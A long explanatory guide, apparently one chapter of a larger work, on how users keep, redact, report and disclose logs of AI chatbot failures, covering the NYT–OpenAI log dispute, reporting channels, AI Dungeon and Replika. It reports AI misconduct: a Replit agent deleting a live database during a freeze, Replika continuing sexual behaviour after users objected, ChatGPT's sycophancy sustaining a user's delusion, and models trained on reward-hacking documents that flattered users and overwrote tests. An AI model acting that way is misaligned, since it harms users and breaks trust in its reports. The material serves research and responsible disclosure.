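In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and feared that evidence was disappearing. Under the order, chats from most consumer accounts could remain in a separate store after users deleted them. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in late September 2025, but it still had to hold the logs it had already set aside.

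The next dispute was over who could read the logs. Andrew Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, a law firm's account of the case, explains that the news organisations first asked for 120 million logs. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifiers removed, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matching conversations.

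OpenAI argued that the full sample would expose people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI* reports that OpenAI compared overhearing an entire private discussion with catching five seconds of it. Li's interviews support that point, since some scientists could be identified only once details accumulated.

Wang rejected the narrower search in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. They reasoned that conversations without copied articles also mattered, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers in general compete with the plaintiffs' journalism. A sample containing only matches also could not have shown what share of conversations included copied articles.

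Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found three protections sufficient: the reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifiers, and a protective order restricting what the parties may do with the material. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. The relatives and colleagues they wrote about had less say in that. Given the re-identification studies, the protective order probably protects all of these people more than removing identifiers does, because it limits who can try to identify them.

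The parties still disagree about what OpenAI kept. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The pseudonymous Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* that they also accused OpenAI of making the data it handed over unfit for analysis. In August, Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. No ruling on sanctions seems to have followed, so Stein's decision is the latest known ruling on the logs. In November the case was still waiting for summary judgment, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US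 government included, against New York Times*.

### Whole logs or restricted access

The best argument for publishing whole logs is that whoever cuts a log controls what readers can conclude from it. Readers of the LaMDA interview could not check Lemoine's editing. Whoever holds a restricted log may also have something to hide. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI asked the court to keep the material sealed, and the lawsuits were about OpenAI's own conduct. People can also use public logs to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the logs were saved. Researchers have since used the ShareChat conversations to study how people question a chatbot's answers and how they learn from it.

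The argument for restricting access is that it can be widened later, while publication can't be undone. OpenAI removed its checkbox within days of the press reports, but other people already had copies by then. Redaction reduces the danger, but nobody can tell by how much for a particular log, and the people who bear the risk often had no say. Wen and Li are keeping their interview transcripts private because the interviews, though invented, describe real people. They are designing a service that will let others run tests on the transcripts.

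The evidence favours restricting access to a log when it contains details of other people's private lives. A trusted outside reader can address most of the concern about selective editing by comparing the edited log with the original. Disputes can still continue under restriction, as in the *Times* case, where the parties are still arguing about what one side kept even with two judges supervising. An ordinary user has no judge, so they should name the outside reader in the published report and let that person speak freely about whether the account is fair.

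Researchers can also publish their results without the conversations. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) comes with labels for each conversation and the numbers behind its charts, but no message text apart from two de-identified excerpts. Other people can check the arithmetic, but they have to get the conversations from the original collections to check the labels.

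When a failure recurs, it is often better to reproduce it with invented details than to publish the original log. The nurse can open a new chat, invent a patient of the same age who takes the same two drugs, and ask again. If the chatbot gives the same dangerous answer, she can publish the new log in full and keep her sister's log private.

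## Harmful content, and whom to tell before publishing

Replacing real people in a log with invented ones protects their privacy, but some logs are dangerous no matter who appears in them, such as those containing working instructions for a weapon. Before publishing such a log, the user has to decide how much of it readers need to see and whom to tell about the failure first.

### What to leave out

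| What the log contains | What to withhold | What evidence survives |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | Materials, quantities, steps and working code | The general topic, the fact that the model answered, and an expert's judgement of the answer |
| A repeatable way to trigger a harmful failure | The prompt, and any description of how it works | The number of attempts and failures, the model and date, and a second tester's result |
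| Details of suicide or self-harm | The method, the place, any note, and replies that encourage the act | The order of events, with counts of the user's warnings and the chatbot's offers of help |
| Abuse of a named person, or a false claim about them | The name and the wording | The type of abuse or claim, and the source that shows the claim is false |

The user keeps the complete log and can publish its hash beside the edited version, in case a trusted reader later has to check the original.

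Readers who see only "[steps removed]" can't tell whether the steps would have worked. An expert has to judge that, ideally one who works for the developer or has agreed to keep the log private. Nobody should check dangerous instructions by following them. The expert should also consider whether the answer reveals more than a web search would. OpenAI's safety bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) that only produce information anyone could easily find with a search engine (OpenAI, 2026).

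Whether to publish a prompt depends on who could get hurt. Someone who repeats the nurse's question gets bad advice about an invented patient, so the nurse should publish the exact wording and let others test it. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a web page or email so that another person's AI agent will obey it. Publishing one could hurt strangers, so the wording should go only to the developer and others who can help fix it. The public report can give the model, the date, the success rate (14 of 20 attempts), and the name of a second person who repeated the test privately. It shouldn't hint at the approach, because a skilled reader may need only a general description to recreate the attack.

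The World Health Organization's guidance for media professionals covering suicide, updated in 2023, advises against describing the method, naming the place or reporting the contents of a suicide note. It asks reporters to include information about where to get help and warns against reducing a death to a single cause, which is easy to do when the evidence is a chat log. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that suicides rose by about 13% after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the coverage named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. These figures may not apply to chat logs, but a chatbot's replies are addressed to "you", which seems a good reason to quote even less of them.

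A family could still show a serious failure without any of those details. For example, they might write that a man mentioned wanting to die in 31 messages over nine days, and that the chatbot twice gave him a crisis number and five times discouraged him from telling his relatives. If the person in the log may still be at risk, getting them help comes before any report.

Posting a chatbot's false accusation to expose the error also spreads the accusation, and in many countries repeating it carries legal risk. A user can instead write that the chatbot accused "a local teacher" of theft and that court records show no such case. The person accused can choose to post the reply itself, as Marvin von Hagen did with Bing's reply about him.

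Sexual images of children are an exception to the advice to save everything first. Even possessing them can be illegal, whether real or generated, and a good motive may be no defence. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures and found guidance on this material in only one, the AI Incident Database. A user who comes across it should not copy, screenshot or forward it, but should report it to the national body that handles it, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

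### Can published failures make later models worse?

Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which can include accounts of AI systems behaving badly. Some researchers worry that models learn from these accounts how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. In 2025, the researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend.

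In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this. They further trained an existing model on invented documents about reward hacking, which means gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task. Although the documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it, the model flattered users more and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in a coding task. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour, though some subtler effects could remain.

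Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, and they differed only in their training text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the text. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

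The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers used the rest to test whether any effect would spread to other situations.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
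| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus accounts of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus accounts of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the added accounts of bad behaviour took the model from choosing the aligned option slightly more than half the time to choosing it about half the time. They had no effect in the other scenarios. Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers teach them to be helpful and to follow rules. After a simple version of this, the model trained on the bad accounts made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, but they also report that bad accounts added only late in training caused a lasting increase in misaligned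 choices.

The fall from 45% to 31% is better evidence that existing text about AI does some harm. But the blocked terms removed news, fiction and research along with accounts of real failures, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of users' logs. The models were also much weaker than current commercial ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. The test had the models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting.

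The amount of added text matters too. The accounts of bad behaviour came to about 5.5 billion tokens, with an average of 2,780 documents for each covered scenario. Roose's 10,000-word Bing transcript would be about 13,000 tokens, so matching that total would take more than 400,000 such transcripts. One user's log is therefore very unlikely to have a measurable effect, and the evidence is too weak to justify keeping a failure secret. Adding good examples also changed the models far more than removing bad ones, and developers can add good examples themselves.

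### What a canary string can do

A group that publishes a large collection of failures may still want to keep it out of training data. It can put a canary string, a long random code, in every document. Developers can then search for the string and drop any document that contains it. The string also allows a rough check later. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, the model's training data almost certainly included text that contained it.

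This only works if developers cooperate and their filters catch everything. BIG-bench, a large set of test tasks for language models, had a canary string in its files, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's training data had accidentally included parts of it.

The string also protects only the copies that contain it. Cropped screenshots and news stories that quote the log leave it out, and adding a string later doesn't protect copies that developers have already collected. A model may have been trained on the document even if it can't complete the string. Developers also don't know to look for a new string, so it makes sense to include one they already filter for, plus a new one for tracing the group's own documents.

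### Comparing the channels

| Channel | What it asks for | Who checks the report | How fast it acts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's feedback button or form | A rating or category, often with a comment | The company's staff, if anyone | Often no reply | Other developers and the public |
| Formal flaw report | The affected system, the likely harm and usually the steps to reproduce it | Specialists at the company or a coordinating body | Weeks to months before publication, where the rules allow it | Anything outside the programme's scope, often including harmful answers |
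| AI Incident Database | Seven required fields, with published coverage as the usual source | The database's editors | Usually after the press has reported the case | Most failures that no news outlet covered |
| OECD monitor | Nothing from users, since it collects news articles | Software, which also writes the summary and labels | After news coverage | The log itself, and failures without coverage |
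| California's SB 53 portal | The date, a short description and why the incident qualifies | State officials, who may choose not to review it | No deadline for public reports | Nearly all ordinary failures |
| Journalist | The original log and a way to verify it | The reporter and editors, who normally ask the company for comment | Days to months | Whatever the outlet doesn't consider news |
| Public post | Nothing | Readers, afterwards | At once | Any check before other people repeat it |

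A feedback button can be useful if it gives the user a reference number. In the Claude Code dispute, Anthropic's staff used such identifiers to find the right transcripts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Google's thumbs-down button let them label a reply as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and had no way to describe how they had produced the reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

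Even organisations that reply to reports may not ask for the details their staff need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it (through the website, an app or another company's product) and where the user was, but most forms request only the model's name. The people who receive reports also want to know whether the failure is already public, but only Google and CERT/CC ask about this on their forms. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. Users can add these details to any report they send.

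Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's vulnerability form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database accept anonymous reports. Whistleblowers and users who fear losing their accounts should check for this option first.

The OECD monitor is good for finding news coverage but poor for checking details. One entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, collects 15 articles about the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. The monitor's software labelled 14 of them as describing an incident, where harm has happened, and the other as describing a hazard, where harm could happen. The entry also treats nearly 700 cases as a single incident.

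### California's reporting route

Members of the public can report AI failures to the state of California, but only those that count as a "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) required the Office of Emergency Services to create a way for developers and the public to report these incidents. By August 2026, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center was inviting confidential reports from the public through an online portal, linked from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027, so it is too early to tell whether public reports have any effect.

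Few users will ever have a log of an incident that the law covers. It covers deaths and injuries that result from theft of a frontier model or from loss of control over one. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Neither the deleted Replit database nor the nurse's dangerous advice about ibuprofen would count.

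The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. All of these reports are exempt from public records requests. The yearly summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it may leave out some reports from the public. The law's new protections against retaliation apply to developers' employees who work on these risks, not to users.

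The law also requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact the company, and this less prominent provision may help more people. If a failure doesn't meet California's definition, it is usually better to report it to a regulator that already covers the subject, such as a data protection authority if a chatbot reveals someone's private information.

### Legal protection and the proposal of March 2025

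People who deliberately look for failures can get into trouble because developers' usage rules often forbid attempts to produce harmful content. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. A user who finds one bad answer by accident is at less risk than someone who then repeats the prompt twenty times to measure how often it fails. If the answer was dangerous, it is safer to get the developer's written permission before testing further.

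In March 2025, Shayne Longpre, then a PhD candidate at MIT, and more than 30 other researchers proposed a way to fix this. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, he described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), the proposal had three parts:

- A standard report form, with rules for good-faith testing. Testers should not harm users, should protect privacy and should report responsibly.
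- A safe harbour, meaning that companies would promise not to sue people who follow the rules or ban their accounts.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to all affected developers and track what they did about it. A flaw in one model often exists in others with similar training data or design.

Developers have adopted only parts of this. Longpre and colleagues have built FLARE-AI, an online report form that starts with three yes-or-no questions and then shows only the fields that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory and the full version has up to 30. The tool is meant to send one report to every organisation the user selects, but at its launch in July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that could deliver to only a few. Users can still download the finished report and send it themselves,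 so the tool is already useful as a checklist.

Legal protection has improved more in written policy than in practice. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. It helps only if the company whose system is being tested has adopted it. CyberScoop compared it to a 2022 US Justice Department policy against charging people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

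In March 2026, OpenAI opened its safety bounty to public applications. It covers agents that take harmful actions. It also covers prompt injections that work at least half the time, so one that succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts would not qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for some types. It may also consider other flaws that lead directly to harm.

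According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms require its permission to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its newer programme, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks on other systems, is much less restrictive. Anyone can report without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But it pays nothing and initially covered only one model, Claude Fable 5. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their formal disclosure programmes.

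Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and both want an independent body to grade reports. But their main complaint about NDAs is based on the companies' own published terms.

### Publish now, later or not at all

One argument for publishing immediately is that private reports can go nowhere, as Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI did. Public posts often get faster results. After Lemkin complained publicly about Replit, its chief executive confirmed the deletion within days. Users also can't protect themselves from a failure they haven't heard about. But a warning rarely needs the dangerous details. "This agent can delete a live database during a freeze" is enough for other customers to make a backup, and it gives an attacker nothing new.

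Staged disclosure means telling the developer first and publishing the details later, usually on a date set in advance. CERT/CC normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix is ready. Google's Project Zero, a group that looks for security flaws, usually allows 90 days. Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software that found outside disclosure led companies to release fixes much sooner.

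The best objection is that AI failures don't have clean fixes. A developer can make a jailbreak work less often without stopping it completely, and users may not be able to tell which version of the model they are testing. Users can handle this by reporting how often the failure occurs after the change and how many attempts they made. A company could also keep asking for more time, but a fixed publication date solves that problem.

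Private reporting is the safest choice for content that could help someone cause mass harm. It also suits people who want to keep their own or their family's crisis private. But the company then decides how serious the failure is, and may have reasons to play it down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect, but don't show, that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record of a known risk could help people sue them. The incentive is plausible. Users can reduce this problem by also sending the report to CERT/CC or another affected developer, as long as they haven't signed an agreement that forbids it.

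Staged disclosure is the best default for a failure that someone could use against other people. The procedure below makes exceptions when waiting would do more harm or when the details should never be made public.

1. If anyone is in immediate danger, contact the emergency services or a crisis line. If the log contains sexual material involving children, don't copy it, and report it to the national body.
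2. Ask whether a stranger could use the log or its prompt to hurt someone. If not, protect the people in the log, send it to the developer and publish it when it is ready.
3. If a stranger could, and the failure is already hurting people, publish a warning without the dangerous details and send the full record privately.
4. If nobody seems to have been hurt yet, report privately and give the developer a publication date, such as 90 days away. Read the terms first, and don't sign an NDA without being willing to stay silent indefinitely.
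5. If no person has replied after two weeks, try a coordinating body, or a journalist who agrees to hold back the details.
6. On the publication date, publish the edited version and state what the developer did. Keep weapon instructions private even after a fix, because they still work when the model no longer provides them.

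## How small creative groups keep a shared record

People who write fiction with a model, role-play with it or explore its behaviour together can compare their logs. They tend to use one model for far longer than most people do. Mimi, a player of the text game AI Dungeon, claimed to have written more than a million words with it, according to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database. Someone with that much practice notices when the model starts behaving differently, and can ask other members whether they see the same change.

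Small groups rarely publish their records or rules. The best-documented cases come from much larger communities, where a few volunteers did most of the recording.

### AI Dungeon players in 2021

In AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model continues the story. On 27 April 2021, Latitude, the company behind the game, switched on a filter for sexual content involving minors without telling players first.

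AI Dungeon players posted screenshots of the content filter's mistakes. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* described a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and another in which a mother could not hug her children goodbye. TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* (2021) gave the example of the flagged phrase "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Other players posted stories that the filter should have caught but didn't. The screenshots showed both kinds of error, but not how often they occurred. Latitude, the company behind the game, later conceded in *OpenAI and Filters* that it had rushed out a "poorly executed" filter to meet a demand from OpenAI, which supplied its main model.

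Players also wanted to know whether staff could read their unpublished stories, and Latitude confirmed that they could. Staff reviewed flagged stories, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too.

Days earlier, a security researcher called AetherDevSecOps had found a flaw that exposed every unpublished story. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), a repost of the researcher's report, describes an analysis of 188,000 adventures. Explicit words appeared in 31.4% of them, and explicit or ambiguous words in 46.3%. The researcher published only phrases that players had typed in at least ten different adventures, and said they had deleted the collected stories. Publishing only totals and common phrases protected the players fairly well, but none of them had agreed to have their stories collected. Latitude confirmed the flaw in *2021 API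 Vulnerability* but could say only that the researcher claimed to have deleted the data.

Unlike the screenshots, this count had a denominator, but the researcher misread it. The report states that almost half of the "userbase" was involved in such stories, but the 46.3% figure is a share of adventures. The analysis included up to five adventures per player, so the share of players could be quite different.

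Another investigation started from a community joke about characters such as Count Grey and Doctor Kovas, who kept turning up in unrelated games. In May 2021, a player using the name AuroraPurgatio traced them to a training file. Latitude had built the file from 93 interactive stories and removed it from its public GitHub page in 2019, but the page's history still contained a copy. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, had confirmed on Twitter that the game was trained on the file. The stories included scenes of child murder and sexual assault. When AuroraPurgatio typed the characters' names into the game, the model tended to give them the same roles as in the file.

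This is good evidence that the models had learned from those stories. It doesn't prove AuroraPurgatio's larger claim that the file was the main source of the content Latitude had begun to ban. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the newer version of the game, had already learned from a vast amount of web text, which may have included the same stories. Some players also asked for such content. A fair test would compare how often such content appeared after neutral prompts with and without the extra training, and only the companies could have run it.

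In late May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the forum 4chan. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, a contractor labelling data for OpenAI posted them, and one player may have put real names and places into a story. Stories can expose real people, so a group has to redact them like any other log.

AI Dungeon's rating on Google Play fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that in August 2021 Latitude stopped blocking players whose text triggered OpenAI's filter and sent those requests to its own models instead. Under a later policy, Latitude does not moderate unpublished single-player stories. The players' complaints probably helped bring about these policy changes, but they may not have been the only reason,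 because Latitude had also stopped using OpenAI as its main supplier.

### Replika users in February 2023

Replika is a companion app in which each user talks to one chatbot character, sometimes for years. On 3 February 2023, an Italian regulator found that the app broke EU data protection law, partly because it did not check users' ages, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* (2023). Within 24 hours, TweakTown reported, users in many countries were describing the same change. Their characters now refused or avoided the erotic role-play users had paid for.

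A single log of Replika refusing a request would have been weak evidence, because a chatbot may refuse for many reasons. Matching reports from different countries, posted before the company had commented, pointed to a change in the product. Eugenia Kuyda, who runs Replika's parent company, Luka, confirmed on 12 February that the new filters would stay. In March she acknowledged that users' stories had in common the loss of their character's personality. Vice (2023) reported that people with accounts from before 1 February could return to the old version. The AI Incident Database preserves the users' reports as *Incident 474*.

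The blogger giovanh (2023), in *Replika*, compared users' posts with Luka's statements. In late January, Kuyda had promised users that "we're not taking anything away". After the change, Luka's PR firm stated that the app did not offer sexual interactions, although its advertisements had promoted them. The contradictions are real, but giovanh also concludes that Luka planned the removal and misled customers for money. A hurried response to the regulator could have produced some of the same contradictions. However, giovanh writes that the filtering began in January, before the Italian decision, and a few dated logs from that month showing the new scripted refusals would strongly support this.

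### Eight hundred complaints without logs

Replika's users had complained for years about the opposite problem, sexual harassment by the chatbot. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews of the app, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and long reviews, then used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as harassment complaints. Human readers rejected 240, leaving 800.

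| Complaint | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Continued sexual behaviour after the user objected | 177 |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 106 |
| Sexual or romantic messages followed by an offer to subscribe | 93 |
| Failure of settings, downvotes or commands to stop | 85 |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 |

One review can appear in several rows. In 21 reviews, the writers identified themselves as minors.

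So many similar complaints over several years make it very likely that the problem was real. Kuyda herself told Vice that the chatbot sometimes took romantic conversations further. The complaints also rose and fell with changes to the app. They peaked at 2.97% of monthly reviews in December 2022 (the paper's text misprints the year as 2023), when the app extended erotic selfies to male characters, and fell after the February filters. Namvarpour and colleagues could date the selfie features because users had kept a public log of the app's updates, a simple record that any group could maintain.

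The 800 cases make up 2.3% of the negative reviews studied, but nobody can calculate a harassment rate from them because most conversations never lead to a review. The count may also be too low. Human readers checked the reviews GPT-3.5 had flagged, but they looked for complaints it had missed only in a test sample of 500. The researchers also excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens to save money, and those were probably the most detailed.

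Without logs, outsiders can't see what the user wrote before the unwanted message, which relationship setting was on, or whether "no" came before or after an hour of flirting. They also can't tell whether an offer to subscribe came from the model or from a company script. Some reviewers reported that the chatbot claimed to be watching them through the phone's camera. The researchers reasonably think the model made this up. A log could confirm that the chatbot made the claim, but checking whether the app used the camera would require the phone's records. Even a reviewer who didn't want to publish an intimate conversation could have added the date, the relationship setting and whether they had told the chatbot to stop.

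### Conversations between models

Some hobbyists set up long conversations between AI models and publish them. Infinite Backrooms, an archive that Andy Ayrey started in 2024, contains conversations between copies of Anthropic's Claude. Readers noticed that these often drifted towards mysticism. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a similar drift in its own tests of Claude Opus 4. The archive alone could not have shown how common this was, because people tend to pass around the strangest examples. Little is public about how such groups check claims or decide what to publish.

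### Failure or fiction?

A threatening message in a horror story may be what the players wanted. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) sorts harmful behaviour by Replika into types and puts 16.3% of the instances under sexual misconduct, which often arose from role-play. In one instance, Replika persisted after the user wrote that they were not interested in sex. A reader can recognise the failure because the user's message set a limit.

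Groups can set limits before they start. Suppose four friends writing a ghost story with a model agree that the child in it will come to no harm, and they put this in a note that they give the model. If the model then writes the child's death, anyone who reads the note can see that it broke an instruction. Without the note, a reader of the log could take the death for a normal part of a ghost story.

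A log is harder to interpret when several people wrote it. In AI Dungeon's multiplayer mode, players take turns, and the host can change what the model wrote. A reader who sees only the finished story may blame the model for a line that a player added. A shocking reply may also build on a joke that another player typed an hour earlier. The log should show who wrote each human message and which of the model's replies players edited or regenerated.

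Latitude explains that when a story grows too long, the game cuts parts of it from the text the model receives. If the model writes about a dead character as if they were alive, it may no longer have the death scene, so members should check the story's length before they report a new fault.

### Attachment and repeated interpretations

In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues studied 111 posts and 4,401 comments from Replika's main Reddit community. Many users were as attached to their chatbot as they might be to a partner or close friend, and some felt betrayed or abandoned when an update or a bug changed it. Attached users know the chatbot well enough to notice small changes, but they may also remember the old version as better than it was. A group can guard against this by asking the model the same ten questions in new chats every month and saving the answers,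 so that members don't have to rely on memory alone.

An upset user may also accept the chatbot's own account of what happened. One Replika user posted a conversation in which the updated chatbot said the company had killed and replaced "Rose", the character he had married. That account is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked.

Once a forum has settled on an explanation, new members tend to describe their own experience in the same terms. Fifty members may then each report a change they observed but repeat the same theory about its cause, so the Replika reports from the first day are better evidence than similar ones from two weeks later. Popularity can also distort the record. Henriksen and colleagues chose their sample at random, but about half of the posts they drew it from were the community's "top" posts of 2023, which favours whatever other users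 found most engaging.

A small group can reduce this problem by having each member write down what they saw, and what they think caused it, before reading anyone else's account.

### Who holds the archive?

Many groups leave their records with the company whose product they are criticising. According to Latitude's *My Stuff/Your Profile*, the game saves players' adventures to their accounts. This is convenient, but players who lose access to their accounts also lose access to those records. A forum is safer in one way because someone else owns it, but that owner can change the rules. Reddit restricted automated collection in June 2023, which limited how much of the Replika community's record Henriksen and colleagues could gather.

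AuroraPurgatio expected evidence to disappear and copied all 1,604 recorded changes in Latitude's public code history. The backup also included AetherDevSecOps's report, in case Latitude pressed its author to remove it. Other people have since copied both reports to their own websites. Players can also import their AI Dungeon adventures into KoboldAI, a free writing program that can run models on the user's own computer.

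A group can lose access to a volunteer's private archive if only one person has the password. That person may lose interest, fall out with the others or die, and the group may discover only then that nobody else has a copy.

### A one-page working agreement

None of these communities seems to have published full rules for keeping evidence. The agreement below is new and based on what helped and what went wrong in these cases.

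1. Before a shared session, the members write down what the story or experiment may include and what is off limits. They agree on a phrase that means "this is no longer part of the story".
2. Whoever starts the session saves the full log the same day, with the date, product, model name, settings and stored instructions. They mark who typed each message and which replies someone edited or regenerated.
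3. Everyone agrees to the logging before the session begins. Publication needs separate consent from each member whose words appear and from any real person described. Members can withdraw consent until the log is public.
4. A member who was not in the session checks any claimed failure against the full log. If it is safe to repeat the prompt, that member does so and records every attempt.
5. Each member writes their own interpretation before reading the others'. The group keeps all of them with the log, and a published report includes any serious disagreement.
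6. Two named members approve each publication. Nobody posts a shared log alone, but any member may publish a short warning without quotations. If the log could help someone cause harm, the group goes to the developer first.
7. Two members keep encrypted copies in different places and check twice a year that both still open. If one of them leaves, the group appoints a replacement within a month.
8. If the group ends, the holders delete private logs after a year unless everyone in them has agreed to another arrangement, such as giving them to a named archive. Published reports stay online, with the address of someone who can correct them.

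Following the eighth rule will sometimes destroy evidence that a researcher later wants. Keeping everything would be worse for most creative groups, because their logs can contain sexual fantasies or accounts of abuse that members wrote for a few trusted people. If a group finds a serious failure, it can ask members for consent to keep that one log while they are all still in touch.

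## Giving private logs to independent researchers

Someone with a log of a serious AI failure may not want to publish or delete it. They can instead donate it to researchers under agreed conditions, and the researchers publish their findings while keeping most of the conversation private.

### Allan Brooks and his million-word log

Allan Brooks, who ran a small business in Canada, spent 21 days in May 2025 in a ChatGPT conversation that convinced him he had discovered a new kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. He had no history of mental illness. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words, and that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free of that belief.

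Brooks kept the log, and the *New York Times* reported his story. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the article, contacted Brooks and obtained the full transcript. Adler published an analysis of it on 2 October 2025, with Brooks's permission.

Adler also ran parts of the log through some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released earlier that year. These programs check a message for a particular feature, such as whether it validates the user's feelings. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

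In *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Landymore gave the same percentages for ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in general, without mentioning the sample. If Adler drew the 200 messages at random, the omission hardly matters, because the sampling error is within a few percentage points. If he took them from one bad stretch, the figures don't apply to the other weeks.

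The percentages also need to be compared with scores from harmless conversations, since a chatbot that agrees with someone's holiday plans might score highly for agreement too. Adler argued that the "concerning signs were there" for anyone at OpenAI who used the company's own tools. He is probably right about this conversation, but whether staff could have picked it out from millions of others depends on how often the classifiers flag harmless ones.

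Brooks has since sued OpenAI. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in that case, he began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and work tasks, and used it as an ordinary tool for nearly two years. If he still has those chats, a researcher could run a first test by applying the same classifiers to them and measuring how much the scores rose in May 2025. Later reports on the log should also disclose the lawsuit.

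### The reports that ChatGPT never made

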